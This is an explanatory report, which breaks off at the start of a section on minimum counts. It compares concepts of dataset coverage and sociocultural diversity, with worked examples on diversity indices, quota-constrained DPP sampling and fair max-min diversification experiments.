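# Feature-space coverage and sociocultural diversity in dataset curation: are they in tension?

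## What do "coverage" and "diversity" mean for a dataset?

Dataset curation means choosing the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. Budgets limit how many examples a curator can collect, because someone has to find each photograph, recording or document and often pay a person to label it. Suppose a curator can afford 10,000 labelled photographs for a model that will name what a picture shows. The curator wants the photographs to cover the many ways in which pictures differ, so that the model also works on pictures outside the collection. The curator also wants them to represent the different communities whose lives the pictures record, partly for fairness and partly because representation can affect whether the model works at all. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) cites work that linked the narrow geography of standard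 image collections to models making more mistakes on photographs of bridegrooms from Pakistan than on those from the United States.

Some papers report a trade-off between covering the feature space and representing sociocultural groups on a single budget, while others find that the two go together. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga argue that the two sides use different concepts of diversity. "Coverage" is just as ambiguous, so a claim about a trade-off means little until both terms are defined.

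### Features, groups and populations

A feature is a property of an example that a model can use. Some features are recorded, such as the brightness of a photograph, the number of people in it, or the country where someone took it. Others are learned. A trained model can turn a photograph into a list of several hundred numbers, with similar lists for similar pictures, and there is usually no name for what each number represents. The feature space is the set of all possible combinations of these features' values, and each photograph is one point in it.

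Feature spaces are very large. Ten recorded features with five possible values each give 5 to the power of 10, or 9,765,625, combinations. The curator's 10,000 photographs can cover at most about 0.1% of them. Complete coverage is therefore impossible in practice, so any usable definition of coverage has to require less.

Dataset curators want coverage so that a model will generalise, meaning that it will perform well on examples that were not in the training data. They usually check this by holding back part of the dataset, training on the rest and measuring the error on the held-back part. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, point out that the held-back examples come from the same collection as the training examples, so a model can pass this check and still fail when somebody later uses it on other people or in other places.

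Sociocultural diversity is variety among the people or communities in the data, in attributes such as gender, ethnicity, region, language or income. A group's share is the fraction of a dataset or population that belongs to it. If 2,000 of the 10,000 photographs come from South Asia, the South Asian share of the dataset is 20%. Whether that is a lot depends on the reference population, which is the population the curator compares the dataset with. It might be everyone alive, everyone with a camera phone, or the expected users of one product, and the South Asian share is quite different in each.

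Datasets do not always record group membership. A photograph with no country label can still show clothes, buildings and food that affect its learned features. A curator who selects data by those features may therefore change each group's share of the dataset without knowing what the shares are.

### Three concepts of diversity

The vocabulary for diversity comes from philosophy of science. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* (Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2018) is about groups of people such as research teams and citizens' panels, but its definitions require only a collection and a set of categories, so they also apply to datasets. The paper distinguishes three things that people tend to conflate when they use the word "diversity". The context of diversity is the situation that makes some attributes relevant, such as language for a speech dataset or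 perhaps skin tone for a set of medical photographs. A concept of diversity is an understanding of what makes a collection diverse with respect to those attributes. A measure of diversity is a formula that quantifies a concept, and several formulas can quantify the same concept.

Their example is the 2017 Vaisakhi festival in Vancouver, a Sikh harvest and New Year celebration that drew about 50,000 people, most of them Sikhs. Whether the crowd was religiously diverse depends on the concept of diversity one applies. It was not diverse in the sense that nearly everyone belonged to a single religion. It was diverse in a second sense, because the major Sikh sects of North America attended in proportion to their size, and in a third, because the crowd, unlike Canada as a whole, was not mostly Christian.

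The "no" is a judgement about egalitarian diversity. Steel and colleagues base this concept on three properties that Teachman proposed in 1980 for any measure of variation across categories. Diversity is lowest when everyone falls into one category. It is highest when each of the *n* categories has the same share, 1/*n*. An even split over more categories counts as more diverse than an even split over fewer, so four equally sized religious groups are more diverse than three.

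The answer about sects is based on representative diversity, which is greatest when the group shares in the collection match those in the reference population. This measure depends heavily on the choice of population. Steel and colleagues note that the same engineering faculty might look diverse by gender when compared with recent engineering PhDs but not when compared with university undergraduates.

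The comparison with Christian Canada expresses normic diversity, which is departure from a group that somebody treats as the norm, often a dominant one. If every member of a collection belongs to the same category, and that category is not the norm, the collection can be maximally diverse in the normic sense while its egalitarian diversity is zero. The phrase "a diverse candidate" makes sense under the normic concept but not under the egalitarian one, since one person has no distribution. The norm doesn't have to be the largest group. In a patriarchal society where women slightly outnumber men, men can still be the norm, and a group of women would then count as diverse.

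Steel and colleagues call egalitarian diversity a "within-group" concept because it depends only on the collection itself. Representative and normic diversity are "comparative" because they also depend on something outside the collection. Curators can also mix concepts, for instance by matching a population's shares except for some marginalised groups, which they deliberately over-represent.

A numerical example also shows how the concepts differ. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga imagine a population of four ethnic groups, here called A, B, C and D, with shares of 40, 20, 20 and 20%. They compare a balanced sample, a sample that leans towards A and has nobody from D, and a sample that leans towards D and has nobody from A. Scoring these samples requires a measure for each concept.

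For egalitarian diversity the commonest is Blau's index, which is one minus the sum of the squared group shares:

$$B = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of group *i*. The index equals the probability that two members drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, belong to different groups. If everyone is in one group it is zero. For the population above,

$$B = 1 - (0.4^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2) = 1 - 0.28 = 0.72$$

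and for four equal shares,

$$B = 1 - 4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

Equal shares give the highest possible score for four groups, 0.75. The index can be rewritten as $(1 - 1/n) - \sum_i (s_i - 1/n)^2$, which is the maximum minus the sum of each share's squared distance from an equal share. In the population, A is 0.15 above an equal share and the other groups are each 0.05 below it. The squares add up to 0.03, the difference between the maximum and the population's score of 0.72.

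A simple measure of representative diversity is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the sample and its share of the population. It equals the fraction of the sample that the curator would have to replace to match the population exactly, so lower is better. For normic diversity, with A as the norm, the curator can use the share of the sample outside A.

| Sample | Shares of A, B, C, D | Blau's index | Fraction to swap to match the population | Share outside A |
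|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the population | 40, 20, 20, 20% | 0.72 | 0 | 60% |
| Balanced | 25, 25, 25, 25% | 0.75 | 0.15 | 75% |
| Leaning to A | 60, 20, 20, 0% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Leaning to D | 0, 20, 20, 60% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 100% |

A different sample scores highest on each measure: the balanced sample on Blau's index, the copy of the population on match with the population, and the sample with nobody from A on the normic measure. Blau's index also gives the two lopsided samples the same score, because it depends on the sizes of the shares and not on which group holds them. This is a defect for anyone who cares that A has long held power and D has not, and it is why Fazelpour and De-Arteaga introduce the comparative concepts.

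Of the two lopsided samples, the one leaning to A is more diverse in the representative sense, which they define as a match with the population. A curator would have to replace 20% of it to match the population, compared with 40% of the sample leaning to D. Yet they write that the sample leaning to D might count as the more diverse in this sense. That ranking is right for normic diversity, which they introduce in the same passage, so this looks like a slip, and it doesn't affect the definitions.

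Ecologists use Simpson's index for the same purpose as Blau's index, and political scientists use the "effective number of parties", which is one divided by the sum of squared shares. This number is 4 for the balanced sample, about 3.6 for the copy of the population and about 2.3 for either lopsided sample. Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, puts the four samples in the same order. Equal shares score highest on all these formulas because they all measure the egalitarian concept of diversity, and a different concept would make a different composition the target. Switching between the formulas changes the scale and sometimes the ranking of intermediate cases.

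### Three meanings of coverage

Coverage concerns the feature space, of which group membership is at most a small part. At least three ideas go by the name.

Distribution matching means that the examples have the same distribution over the feature space as the reference population. If 7% of the pictures people take are blurred night scenes with more than five people in them, 7% of the pictures in the dataset are too. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, call this "reflection" and contrast it with coverage. But Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, in discussing the dispute, treat coverage of the feature space as representativeness of it, so distribution matching belongs on the list of meanings.

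There are several ways to measure the match. For a single feature, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The earth mover's distance treats the two distributions as piles of soil and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of soil moved times the distance it travels. Comparing many features jointly takes a lot of computation, but checking them one at a time instead can be badly misleading. Suppose half the population are women, half live in the countryside, and the two attributes are unrelated. A dataset of rural women and urban men in equal numbers matches the population on both gender and place, but it has no rural men or urban women.

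Spread coverage means that the examples lie far apart, so that they span much of the feature space. Frequency in the population plays no part. A standard measure is geometric diversity, the squared volume spanned by the feature vectors of the selected examples. If the vectors are the columns of a matrix *D*, then

$$G = \det(D^{\top} D)$$

(Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard take the square root, which leaves every ranking unchanged.) For two photographs whose vectors both have length one, *G* is 1 if the vectors are at right angles, because they span a square. If the vectors are similar, with a cosine of 0.8 between them, *G* falls to 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. If they are identical, the square collapses into a line and *G* is 0. Adding a near-duplicate to a selection therefore brings *G* close to 0, however typical of the population the photograph may be.

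Geometric diversity has two limits that affect how to interpret the experiments discussed later. The volume is always zero when a selection has more examples than the feature vectors have entries. Volumes of different dimensions also aren't comparable, so the measure can rank two selections of fifty photographs but can't compare a selection of fifty with one of sixty, or with the population.

Diversity can depend on distances between categories, much as spread depends on distances between examples. Steel and colleagues allow a diversity concept to weight categories by similarity, so that a group of Christians and Sikhs might count as more diverse than a group of Christians and Jews.

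Minimum-count coverage means having at least a set number of examples for every relevant combination of attribute values. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard give the version with the lowest threshold, which requires at least one observation from each relevant part of the population but doesn't require the proportions to match. Someone who wants a model to learn from those examples, or wants to estimate its error on them, will set a higher minimum. With four regions, three age bands and two genders, there are 24 combinations, so a minimum of 30 photographs each takes 720 of the 10,000 photographs. Adding an attribute with ten values raises that to 7,200. No curator could collect enough photographs to meet a minimum count for all 9.8 million combinations in the earlier example, so the curator has to decide which attributes are relevant, and may or may not include sociocultural ones.

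A made-up dataset shows how the three meanings differ. Suppose the reference population is a pool of 100 photographs, and the only feature is brightness, on a scale from 0 to 10. Seventy are daylight pictures with a brightness of 9, twenty are indoor pictures at 5, and ten are night pictures at 1. The curator can keep ten and is considering a minimum of three for each kind of light. The table compares three possible selections. It uses the average distance between pairs to measure spread, because the geometric volume of ten examples with a single feature is always zero.

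| Selection | Daylight, indoor, night | Earth mover's distance from the pool | Average distance between pairs | At least three of each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 7, 2, 1 | 0 | 2.7 | No |
| Spread out | 5, 0, 5 | 2.4 | 4.4 | No |
| Minimum count | 4, 3, 3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | Yes |

The matched selection reproduces the pool's proportions exactly, but it has only one night picture, from which a model can hardly learn what night looks like. The spread-out selection achieves the largest average distance possible for ten photographs from this pool by leaving out every indoor picture. The third selection meets the minimum but has three times the pool's share of night pictures.

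The empty middle in the example is partly an effect of the measure. Average distance is higher when points bunch at the extremes, much like the kind of diversity that the organisational researchers Harrison and Klein call "separation", which is greatest when a group splits evenly between two opposite poles. Geometric diversity penalises repeated pictures, and in a richer feature space it would not fill a selection with five copies of the same point. Different measures of spread can therefore give different results. Whether a matched selection satisfies the minimum also depends on the budget. With thirty photographs instead of ten, it would contain 21 daylight, 6 indoor and 3 night pictures, which is enough to satisfy the minimum.

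### Miniatures and coverage in the history of sampling

Statisticians faced much the same ambiguity long before anyone curated data for machine learning. In 1979 and 1980, William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on the phrase "representative sampling" in the *International Statistical Review*. The papers covered its use in non-scientific writing, in scientific writing outside statistics, and in the statistical literature, and then the history of the idea from 1895 to 1939. *The William Kruskal Legacy* (Fienberg, Stigler and Tanur, 2007) describes them as tracing how probability sampling grew out of a poorly defined notion of representativeness.

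Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard list the six uses of "representative sample" that Kruskal and Mosteller identified. The phrase can be praise for the data with no argument behind it, a claim that no selective force was at work, a claim that an example is typical or ideal, or a placeholder for a sampling method that the writer goes on to specify. In the other two uses, which matter most here, the sample is either a miniature of the population, which has to keep its proportions, or a sample that covers the population, which has to include its variety in whatever proportions. Distribution matching applies the miniature sense to a feature space, while spread and minimum counts are two ways of making coverage precise.

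The older ideal in official statistics is a sample that is a miniature of the population. Anders Nicolai Kiaer, the director of Norway's statistical office, proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, when some of his colleagues thought anything short of a full count "dangerous". As Chasalow and Levy recount, he promised an "approximate miniature" of the population that would show variation and extreme values as well as averages. In one of his surveys, census figures determined how many people to interview in each rural county, and the surveyors then picked districts to reflect the main industries and the geography. For questions without census figures, Kiaer used an analogy with a small barrel and a large one. If samples drawn from every direction show the same mixture in both barrels, one may study the small barrel to draw conclusions about the large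 one.

Chasalow and Levy explain why no sample can be a miniature in every respect. Nobody can check every variable, and the sample would also have to match on every combination of variables. A perfect miniature would also have to contain a miniature of itself, and so on down to one too small to represent anything. A more immediate problem is that a perfectly proportional sample of 100 people would have to include a tenth of a person for a combination of attributes found in one person in a thousand. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard mention a 2020 project that ran into trouble for a related reason. It could balance the demographics of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for only one attribute at a time, because there were too few images to balance race and gender together.

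In 1971 the statistician Harry Roberts suggested choosing committees by sampling for coverage, to avoid the conscious and unconscious biases of whoever makes the appointments. With a dozen seats, a proportional sample could easily leave small groups without a seat.

A third line of thought, due to Jerzy Neyman in 1934, applied the word "representative" to the sampling method rather than the sample. If the statistician knows each person's chance of selection, the sample can be very unbalanced, because weights will correct the estimates afterwards. One survey of US adults that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite deliberately oversampled Black people, Hispanic people and adults aged 18 to 24 to get enough coverage of each group. It then weighted the answers to match the proportions of the civilian population, making the weighted sample a miniature of that population.

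Machine learning inherited these terms and the confusion about them. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 140 papers that introduced datasets at two large conferences in 2021, and found that some curators sampled to cover the input space and others to mimic a population. Calling a dataset "representative" doesn't make clear which aim its curators had. Algorithms that condense a large dataset into a small "representative set" usually aim to remove redundancy. As Chasalow and Levy point out, the subset represents the original dataset, which may itself poorly represent any population outside it. They also discuss the "user-representative sets" of Buolamwini and Raji, who study bias in facial analysis. These sets give every subgroup of a system's users an equal share, which this report calls egalitarian diversity. Chasalow and Levy suggest that calling such a set representative could still be justified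 because it may hold enough data for accurate predictions about members of every relevant group, which they describe as "a kind of coverage".

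## Does selecting data for spread in feature space reduce demographic diversity?

Celis, Deshpande and colleagues (2016) argued in *How to be Fair and Diverse?* that a small sample that is well spread over the feature space isn't necessarily fair to the social groups in the data, or vice versa. Their illustration has one row of pictures that look very different from each other but are unbalanced by gender and race, a second row that is balanced but looks monotonous, and a third that is both varied and balanced. They claimed that a curator who selects only for spread may lose demographic balance and that one who insists on balance may lose some spread, but not that the two aims exclude each other.

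The 2016 paper measured fairness by the Shannon entropy of the group shares, a measure of egalitarian diversity. The full version, *Fair and Diverse DPP-based Data Summarization* (Celis, Keswani and colleagues, 2018), lets the curator choose any group quotas, including ones that match the shares in the original data.

### Sampling in proportion to volume

Both papers measure spread by geometric diversity, the squared volume introduced earlier. They write the feature vectors of the selected examples *S* as the rows of a matrix $V_S$, so the squared volume is $\det(V_S V_S^{\top})$. A determinantal point process, or DPP, is a random way of choosing a subset in which the probability of each subset is proportional to its squared volume. For subsets of a fixed size *k*,

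$$P(S) = \frac{\det(V_S V_S^{\top})}{\sum_{|T|=k} \det(V_T V_T^{\top})}$$

A subset with twice the squared volume of another is twice as likely to be selected. Selecting one photograph makes similar photographs less likely to be selected, because they would add little volume. "Free selection" here means sampling from this process without quotas.

The version with quotas assigns zero probability to every subset that breaks them and keeps the probabilities of the other subsets in the same proportions. Celis and colleagues prove that, among all distributions that respect the quotas, this one is closest to selection without quotas in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

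Exact sampling with quotas is computationally intractable in general, so the 2018 paper offers an approximate algorithm called Sample and Project:

1. Pick any group whose quota is not yet full.
2. Draw one example from that group, with probability proportional to the squared length of its current vector.
3. From the current vector of every example in the pool, subtract the part that points in the same direction as the drawn example's vector.
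4. Repeat until all the quotas are full.

The third step, the subtraction, is mostly what spreads out the selection. A near-duplicate of the drawn example points in almost the same direction, so the subtraction leaves it with almost no length and the algorithm will hardly ever draw it. The method relies on the fact that the squared volume of a selection, which is a determinant, equals the product of the squared lengths its vectors had when the algorithm drew them.

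The paper also proves a limit on how much the algorithm can distort the intended probabilities, provided that each group is reasonably varied. But the limit is very loose. With two quotas of 200, it allows a subset to be selected too often by a factor of at least 200! × 200!, a number with 750 digits. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the algorithm's quality than this limit.

### Four vectors and a quota

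Suppose group A has two examples, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and group B has two, with vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). All four vectors have length one. The curator can keep two examples, so there are six possible pairs.

| Pair | Groups | Squared volume | Probability under free selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | A, A | 1 | 32.5% |
| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | A, B | 0.64 | 20.8% |
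| (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6) | A, B | 0.64 | 20.8% |
| (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | A, B | 0.36 | 11.7% |
| (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) | A, B | 0.36 | 11.7% |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) | B, B | 0.08 | 2.5% |

Without a quota, the pair with the largest squared volume has both examples from A and a squared volume of 1. Requiring one example from each group lowers the maximum to 0.64. Selection without the quota draws two examples from A about thirteen times as often as two from B, and on average A fills 65% of the places although it makes up half the pool.

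Suppose Sample and Project starts with group A and draws (1, 0). Subtracting that direction from B's vectors leaves (0, 0.6) and (0, 0.8), whose squared lengths are 0.36 and 0.64. The algorithm therefore draws (0.6, 0.8) 64% of the time. In this small case, its probabilities exactly match those of the DPP with quotas.

If B's vectors are instead (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same as A's, a curator can take (1, 0) from A and (0, 1) from B. This gives a squared volume of 1, so the quota doesn't reduce the volume. The group sizes and the quota haven't changed, but B now has a member at right angles to a member of A.

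Making B more varied internally would not have been enough. If B's vectors were (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), they would be at right angles, like A's, but the best mixed pair would still have a squared volume of only 0.64. The volume lost to a quota depends on how the groups lie relative to each other in the feature space. A large pool with hundreds of features usually has many more substitutes than four vectors in a plane, so there is reason to expect a smaller loss there.

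### What quotas cost on census records and photographs

Celis and colleagues tested this in 2018 on the Adult dataset, a collection of US census records that fairness researchers often use. They took a random sample of 5,000 complete records, of which 68.3% were from men and 85.7% from people whom the paper labels Caucasian. Each record had only about 50 numerical features, and a selection with more records than features always has zero volume, so they could have selected no more than about 50 records. They therefore added the products of pairs of features, bringing the total to 992. They then selected 400 records at a time and repeated each kind of selection 100 times.

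The table gives the average logarithm of the squared volume. In the last two rows, the sampler spread out the records within each group without regard to the records in the other group.

| Selection of 400 records | Gender as the group | Race as the group |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −67 | −67 |
| Free selection for spread | 489 | 487 |
| Equal quotas | 490 | 476 |
| Proportional quotas | 482 | 488 |
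| Equal quotas, each group separately | 410 | 366 |
| Proportional quotas, each group separately | 409 | 426 |

Two of the quota settings match free selection: equal quotas for gender (490 against 489) and proportional quotas for race (488 against 487). This is based on the numbers in the paper's table. The table's caption and the paper's text instead name proportional quotas for gender and equal quotas for race, which is inconsistent with those numbers.

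Equal quotas for race cause the largest loss, 11 on the logarithmic scale. Assuming natural logarithms, each of the 400 records contributes on average about 2.7% less squared length. Random selection loses about 75% per record by the same calculation. Equal race quotas are also a demanding test, because the pool has only about 715 non-Caucasian records and the quota takes 200 of them.

Selecting from each group separately reduces spread in feature space far more than the quotas themselves do, because the sampler can pick a man's record and a woman's record that are nearly identical. A curator who fills quotas one group at a time might blame the quotas for a loss of spread caused by the separate selection.

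The evidence from photographs is less consistent. In 2016, Celis and colleagues collected the top 200 distinct Google results for each of four searches: male scientists, female scientists, male painters and female painters. When the pool of scientists had equal numbers of men and women, equal quotas made no significant difference to spread. The researchers then kept all the pictures of women and removed pictures of men until men made up between 10% and 50% of the pool. When they selected 40 pictures, selection without quotas achieved significantly greater spread than selection with a quota of 20 men and 20 women. At 10%, the pool would contain about 44 pictures of men, so a quota of 20 leaves little choice among them. The 2018 paper repeated this test with a different sampler and coarser features, and the gap was no longer significant.

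### Free selection can move group shares either way

On Adult, free selection for spread produced a more equal gender split than random sampling. The divergence from equal shares, which is zero at perfect balance, was 0.027 for free selection and 0.075 for random sampling. These values correspond to roughly 39% women in the freely selected records and about 32% in the pool. For race, the divergence was 0.268 for free selection and 0.357 for random sampling, which correspond to non-Caucasian shares of about 18% and about 14%.

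Selecting for spread therefore increased egalitarian diversity on this dataset. It reduced representative diversity, if the pool is the reference population: the divergence from the pool's own gender shares was 0.011 for free selection and 0.001 for random sampling. (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga's view that representative diversity agrees with coverage is about distribution matching, so this result doesn't refute it.)

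A likely explanation is that a large group contains more near-duplicates, and selecting one record makes its near-duplicates less likely to be selected. There may also be a simpler explanation. The researchers turned categorical fields such as race into yes-or-no features, and they don't mention leaving gender or race out of the vectors. If those fields stayed in, they added to the distance between records from different groups, so a mixed selection directly scored higher on the volume measure.

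The photographs gave the opposite result. In the balanced pool of scientists, random sampling was significantly fairer than free selection. A random sample from a balanced pool is already close to balanced, so a systematic preference for one group's pictures can only make it less balanced. In an unbalanced pool, the same preference can help or harm, depending on which group it favours. Neither result supports a general rule that selecting for spread reduces demographic diversity.

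### The theorem about cheap quotas

The 2018 paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect quotas to be cheap. It defines the "price of fairness" as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between selection with quotas, $q^*$, and free selection, *q*. Because selection with quotas is just free selection restricted to the permitted subsets, the definition simplifies to

$$D_{KL}(q^* \,\|\, q) = \log \frac{1}{q(\mathcal{B})}$$

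where $q(\mathcal{B})$ is the probability that free selection happens to satisfy the quotas. If it nearly always does, the price is close to zero.

The price measures how unlikely free selection is to meet the quotas, not how much spread the quotas remove. In the four-vector example, free selection takes one vector from each group 65% of the time, so the price is log(1/0.65), or 0.43. Moving B's vectors onto A's lowers that probability to 50% and raises the price to 0.69, even though the quota no longer reduces the volume. A curator who wants to know how much spread the quotas remove needs to compare the volumes.

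The theorem sets two conditions for quotas to cause little loss of volume. Both concern singular values, which measure how strongly the data extend along each independent direction, ordered from strongest to weakest. The first condition is that each group's singular values drop sharply just after its quota. A group with a quota of 200, for example, must extend strongly in about 200 directions and hardly at all in any other. A 201st member would then add almost no volume, so selection without quotas would also take about 200 members of that group. The second condition is that the number of features is large enough, given the number of selected examples and the ratio of the largest singular value in any group to the smallest in the whole pool.

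These conditions are too strict to explain the Adult results. For two groups, 400 selected records, 992 features and a 90% chance that free selection satisfies the quotas, the first condition requires a drop by a factor of about four million, which would leave only about 400 directions with appreciable strength across both groups. The second condition requires the strongest direction in either group to be at most about 1.3 times as strong as the weakest of the 992. The two conditions can't both hold on data that extend appreciably in more than 400 directions.

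A test on synthetic data in the same paper separates the volume lost by imposing a quota from the volume lost by changing the data to meet the theorem's condition. The researchers generated 200 random vectors, put a third of them in one group and the rest in the other, and selected 100. Selection without a quota roughly reproduced the pool's uneven split. Requiring 50 from each group left the log volume almost unchanged, at 457.2 compared with 457.3. The researchers then shrank the weaker directions within each group, as the theorem suggests. Selection without a quota now produced almost exactly equal shares, but the log volume fell to about 397 with or without the quota, because the data had become less varied. Random vectors are an easy case for quotas, since even a random selection scored 455.7.

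None of these experiments trained a model on the selected data. Celis and colleagues write that "it remains to be seen" how a fairer sampler affects a trained model's accuracy and bias.

### Keeping points apart under quotas

Spread can be measured by the distances between points as well as by volume. Moumoulidou, McGregor and Meliou (2020), in *Diverse Data Selection under Fairness Constraints*, proposed choosing a fixed number of points from each group so that the two closest selected points are as far apart as possible. They measure distance on numerical features such as age or location and set quotas on categories such as gender, so they don't have to decide how many years of age equal a difference in gender. They maximise the smallest distance rather than the sum of all distances because maximising the sum favours points at the edges. In their example of choosing sites for bike-sharing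 stations in downtown Boston, maximising the smallest distance covers the area, while maximising the sum puts the stations on its outskirts.

Without quotas, a simple greedy method starts from any point and repeatedly adds the point furthest from all those selected so far. This guarantees that the smallest distance between selected points is at least half of the best possible, and no fast algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Quotas make the problem harder because a point that is too close to another can only be replaced by a member of the same group, and the replacement may be too close to members of other groups.

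For several years, the guarantees were weaker for larger numbers of groups. Moumoulidou and colleagues guaranteed a quarter of the best possible distance for two groups, but only 1/(3*m* − 1) of it for *m* groups, or 1/41 for 14 groups. Addanki and colleagues improved the fraction to 1/(*m* + 1) in 2022, or 1/15 for 14 groups. Adriaens and Tatti (2025), in *Fair Diversity Maximization with Few Representatives*, improved it somewhat further for selections with no more examples than groups.

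Three papers from September and October 2026 removed the dependence on the number of groups:

- Mahabadi, Narayanan and Sivashankar (2026), in *Local Search for Fair Max-Min Diversification*, guarantee a sixth of the best distance while meeting every quota exactly. Their method also handles overlapping groups, so a record can count towards both a gender quota and a regional one.
- Mestre, Trinh and Wirth (2026), in *Rounding the Ball LP for Fair Max-Min Diversification*, guarantee half the best distance if the curator accepts slightly underfilled quotas. The quotas have to be large for this. With two groups and a tolerated shortfall of 10%, each must be at least 555. They can also meet the quotas exactly and guarantee a quarter, but the running time then grows exponentially with the number of selected examples.
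- Ansari, Azizeddin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Diversity Maximization via Local Search*, guarantee a quarter for any fixed number of groups and a half for two groups, which is the best possible fraction.

The methods of Ansari and colleagues and of Mahabadi and colleagues both start with a selection that already meets the quotas and then repair it. They swap out a selected point that is too close to another, along with any points that conflict with its replacement, for new points from the same groups in the same numbers. Each repair reduces the number of selected points that are too close to a neighbour, so the process must end. The hard part of both papers is proving that a small enough repair always exists. The computation needed to find one grows very quickly with the number of groups, so these methods suit a handful of groups better than dozens.

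All these fractions compare a selection with the best one that meets the quotas, not with the best selection without quotas, so measuring how much the quotas reduce spread takes experiments.

*Streaming Algorithms for Diversity Maximization with Fairness Constraints* (2022) reports the smallest distance between any two items in selections of 20, with and without equal quotas for each group. For selections with quotas, the table shows the best result from any of the paper's algorithms. CelebA contains photographs of faces, Census contains records from the 1990 US census, and Lyrics contains song texts.

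| Dataset and groups | Number of groups | Free selection | Equal quotas | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 2 | 5.02 | 4.17 | 17% |
| Adult, race | 5 | 5.02 | 3.14 | 38% |
| Adult, sex and race | 10 | 5.02 | 2.92 | 42% |
| CelebA, sex | 2 | 13.0 | 11.4 | 12% |
| CelebA, sex and age | 4 | 13.0 | 10.4 | 20% |
| Census, sex | 2 | 35.0 | 31.0 | 11% |
| Census, age | 7 | 35.0 | 21.0 | 40% |
| Census, sex and age | 14 | 35.0 | 19.0 | 46% |
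| Lyrics, genre | 15 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 6% |

Within each of the three demographic datasets, quotas reduced spread more when the groups were finer. The number of groups alone doesn't determine the loss, since quotas for 15 musical genres reduced spread by only 6%. On Adult, proportional quotas reduced spread slightly less than equal ones because they were closer to the mix of groups selected without quotas.

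These losses depend partly on the algorithms, which don't find the best possible selections. On Adult with ten groups, an older algorithm reached a distance of 1.00, so a curator who used it would have estimated the loss at 80% instead of 42%. In *Max-Min Diversification with Fairness Constraints*, Wang, Mathioudakis and colleagues (2023) showed how to find the optimum for about 1,000 items and gave an approximate version for larger datasets. Adriaens and Tatti ran the approximate version on the full datasets, selecting 15 records and keeping each group's quota within about 20% of its proportional share. On Adult, the smallest distance was 5.93 with two groups and 5.25 with ten, a drop of 11%. On Census, it was about 13.3 with either two or 14 groups. Much of the apparent loss from using finer groups may therefore come from strict equal quotas and weak algorithms.

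How much quotas reduce spread depends at least as much on how spread is measured. *Core-sets for Fair and Diverse Data Summarization* (Mahabadi and Trajanovski, 2023) applied three measures to the same task, summarising Reddit messages with quotas that favoured recent ones. The quotas reduced the sum of all pairwise distances by about 1%, the sum of each message's distance to its nearest selected neighbour by between a few per cent and 20%, and the smallest distance by about 50%. The messages were grouped by their age, not by any characteristic of people, but the reason for the differences applies to any kind of group. A selection of 20 items has 190 pairs, and if a quota forces one pair close together, the smallest distance falls sharply while the sum of all distances hardly changes.

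### Spread depends on the chosen features

Every measure so far takes the feature vectors as given. Suppose a curator has two wedding photographs from different cultures, and the features record only the number of people, the lighting and whether the picture was taken indoors. If the photographs match on all three, their vectors are identical, so the distance between them and the squared volume they span are both zero. Selection for spread then treats the second photograph as a duplicate of the first, however different the ceremonies are.

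Now add a feature for the wedding tradition. In a simplified version, the two vectors are (1, *a*) and (1, −*a*), scaled to length one, where the first number stands for everything the photographs share and *a* is the weight of the new feature. The squared volume is

$$G = \frac{4a^2}{(1+a^2)^2}$$

This is 0 at a weight of 0, about 0.04 at 0.1, 0.64 at 0.5, and 1 at a weight of 1. Since the photographs are the same throughout, the curator's choice of weight alone determines whether they count as near-duplicates or as completely different.

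The researchers above usually chose their features for technical reasons. Celis and colleagues used 992 features for the Adult records. The *Streaming Algorithms* experiments measured distance with only six numerical features and used sex and race only to define the groups. For the photographs of scientists and painters, Celis and colleagues sorted small patches of each image into 256 types and counted how often each type occurred. These counts mostly capture local texture and may contain little information about the person's gender, which would help explain why gender quotas reduced spread so little in the balanced pool.

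Learned features (embeddings) have the same limitation, and it is harder to see because the individual numbers have no names. Nguyen and Ploeger (2025), in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, argue that the choice of representation "shapes what is visible and measurable", and warn that the quality of embeddings may vary across topics or dialects. Selection for spread will take few texts in an unfamiliar dialect if the model places them all close together, and may take too many if the model scatters them erratically. The direction of the effect has to be tested for each model and dialect.

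Nguyen and Ploeger also point out that measures based on similarity between embeddings show how alike the examples are but not what the dataset is missing. A selection can score well on spread and still contain nothing from a community, particularly if the pool had nothing from it.

Group quotas partly avoid this problem because they use labels instead of distances. A quota of 200 photographs from South Asia guarantees 200 of them even if their embeddings are very similar to those of photographs taken elsewhere. But the curator still uses distances to choose which 200 to include. If photographs of Punjabi and Tamil weddings have very similar embeddings, the curator can fill the quota, score high on spread, and still include only one of the two kinds of wedding.

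## Do coverage and diversity agree if every group needs a minimum number of examples?

A minimum count is less strict than a quota. The curator must include at least, say, 30 examples from each group but can choose the rest freely. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite work on such minimums, *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018), for the view that coverage and sociocultural diversity agree.

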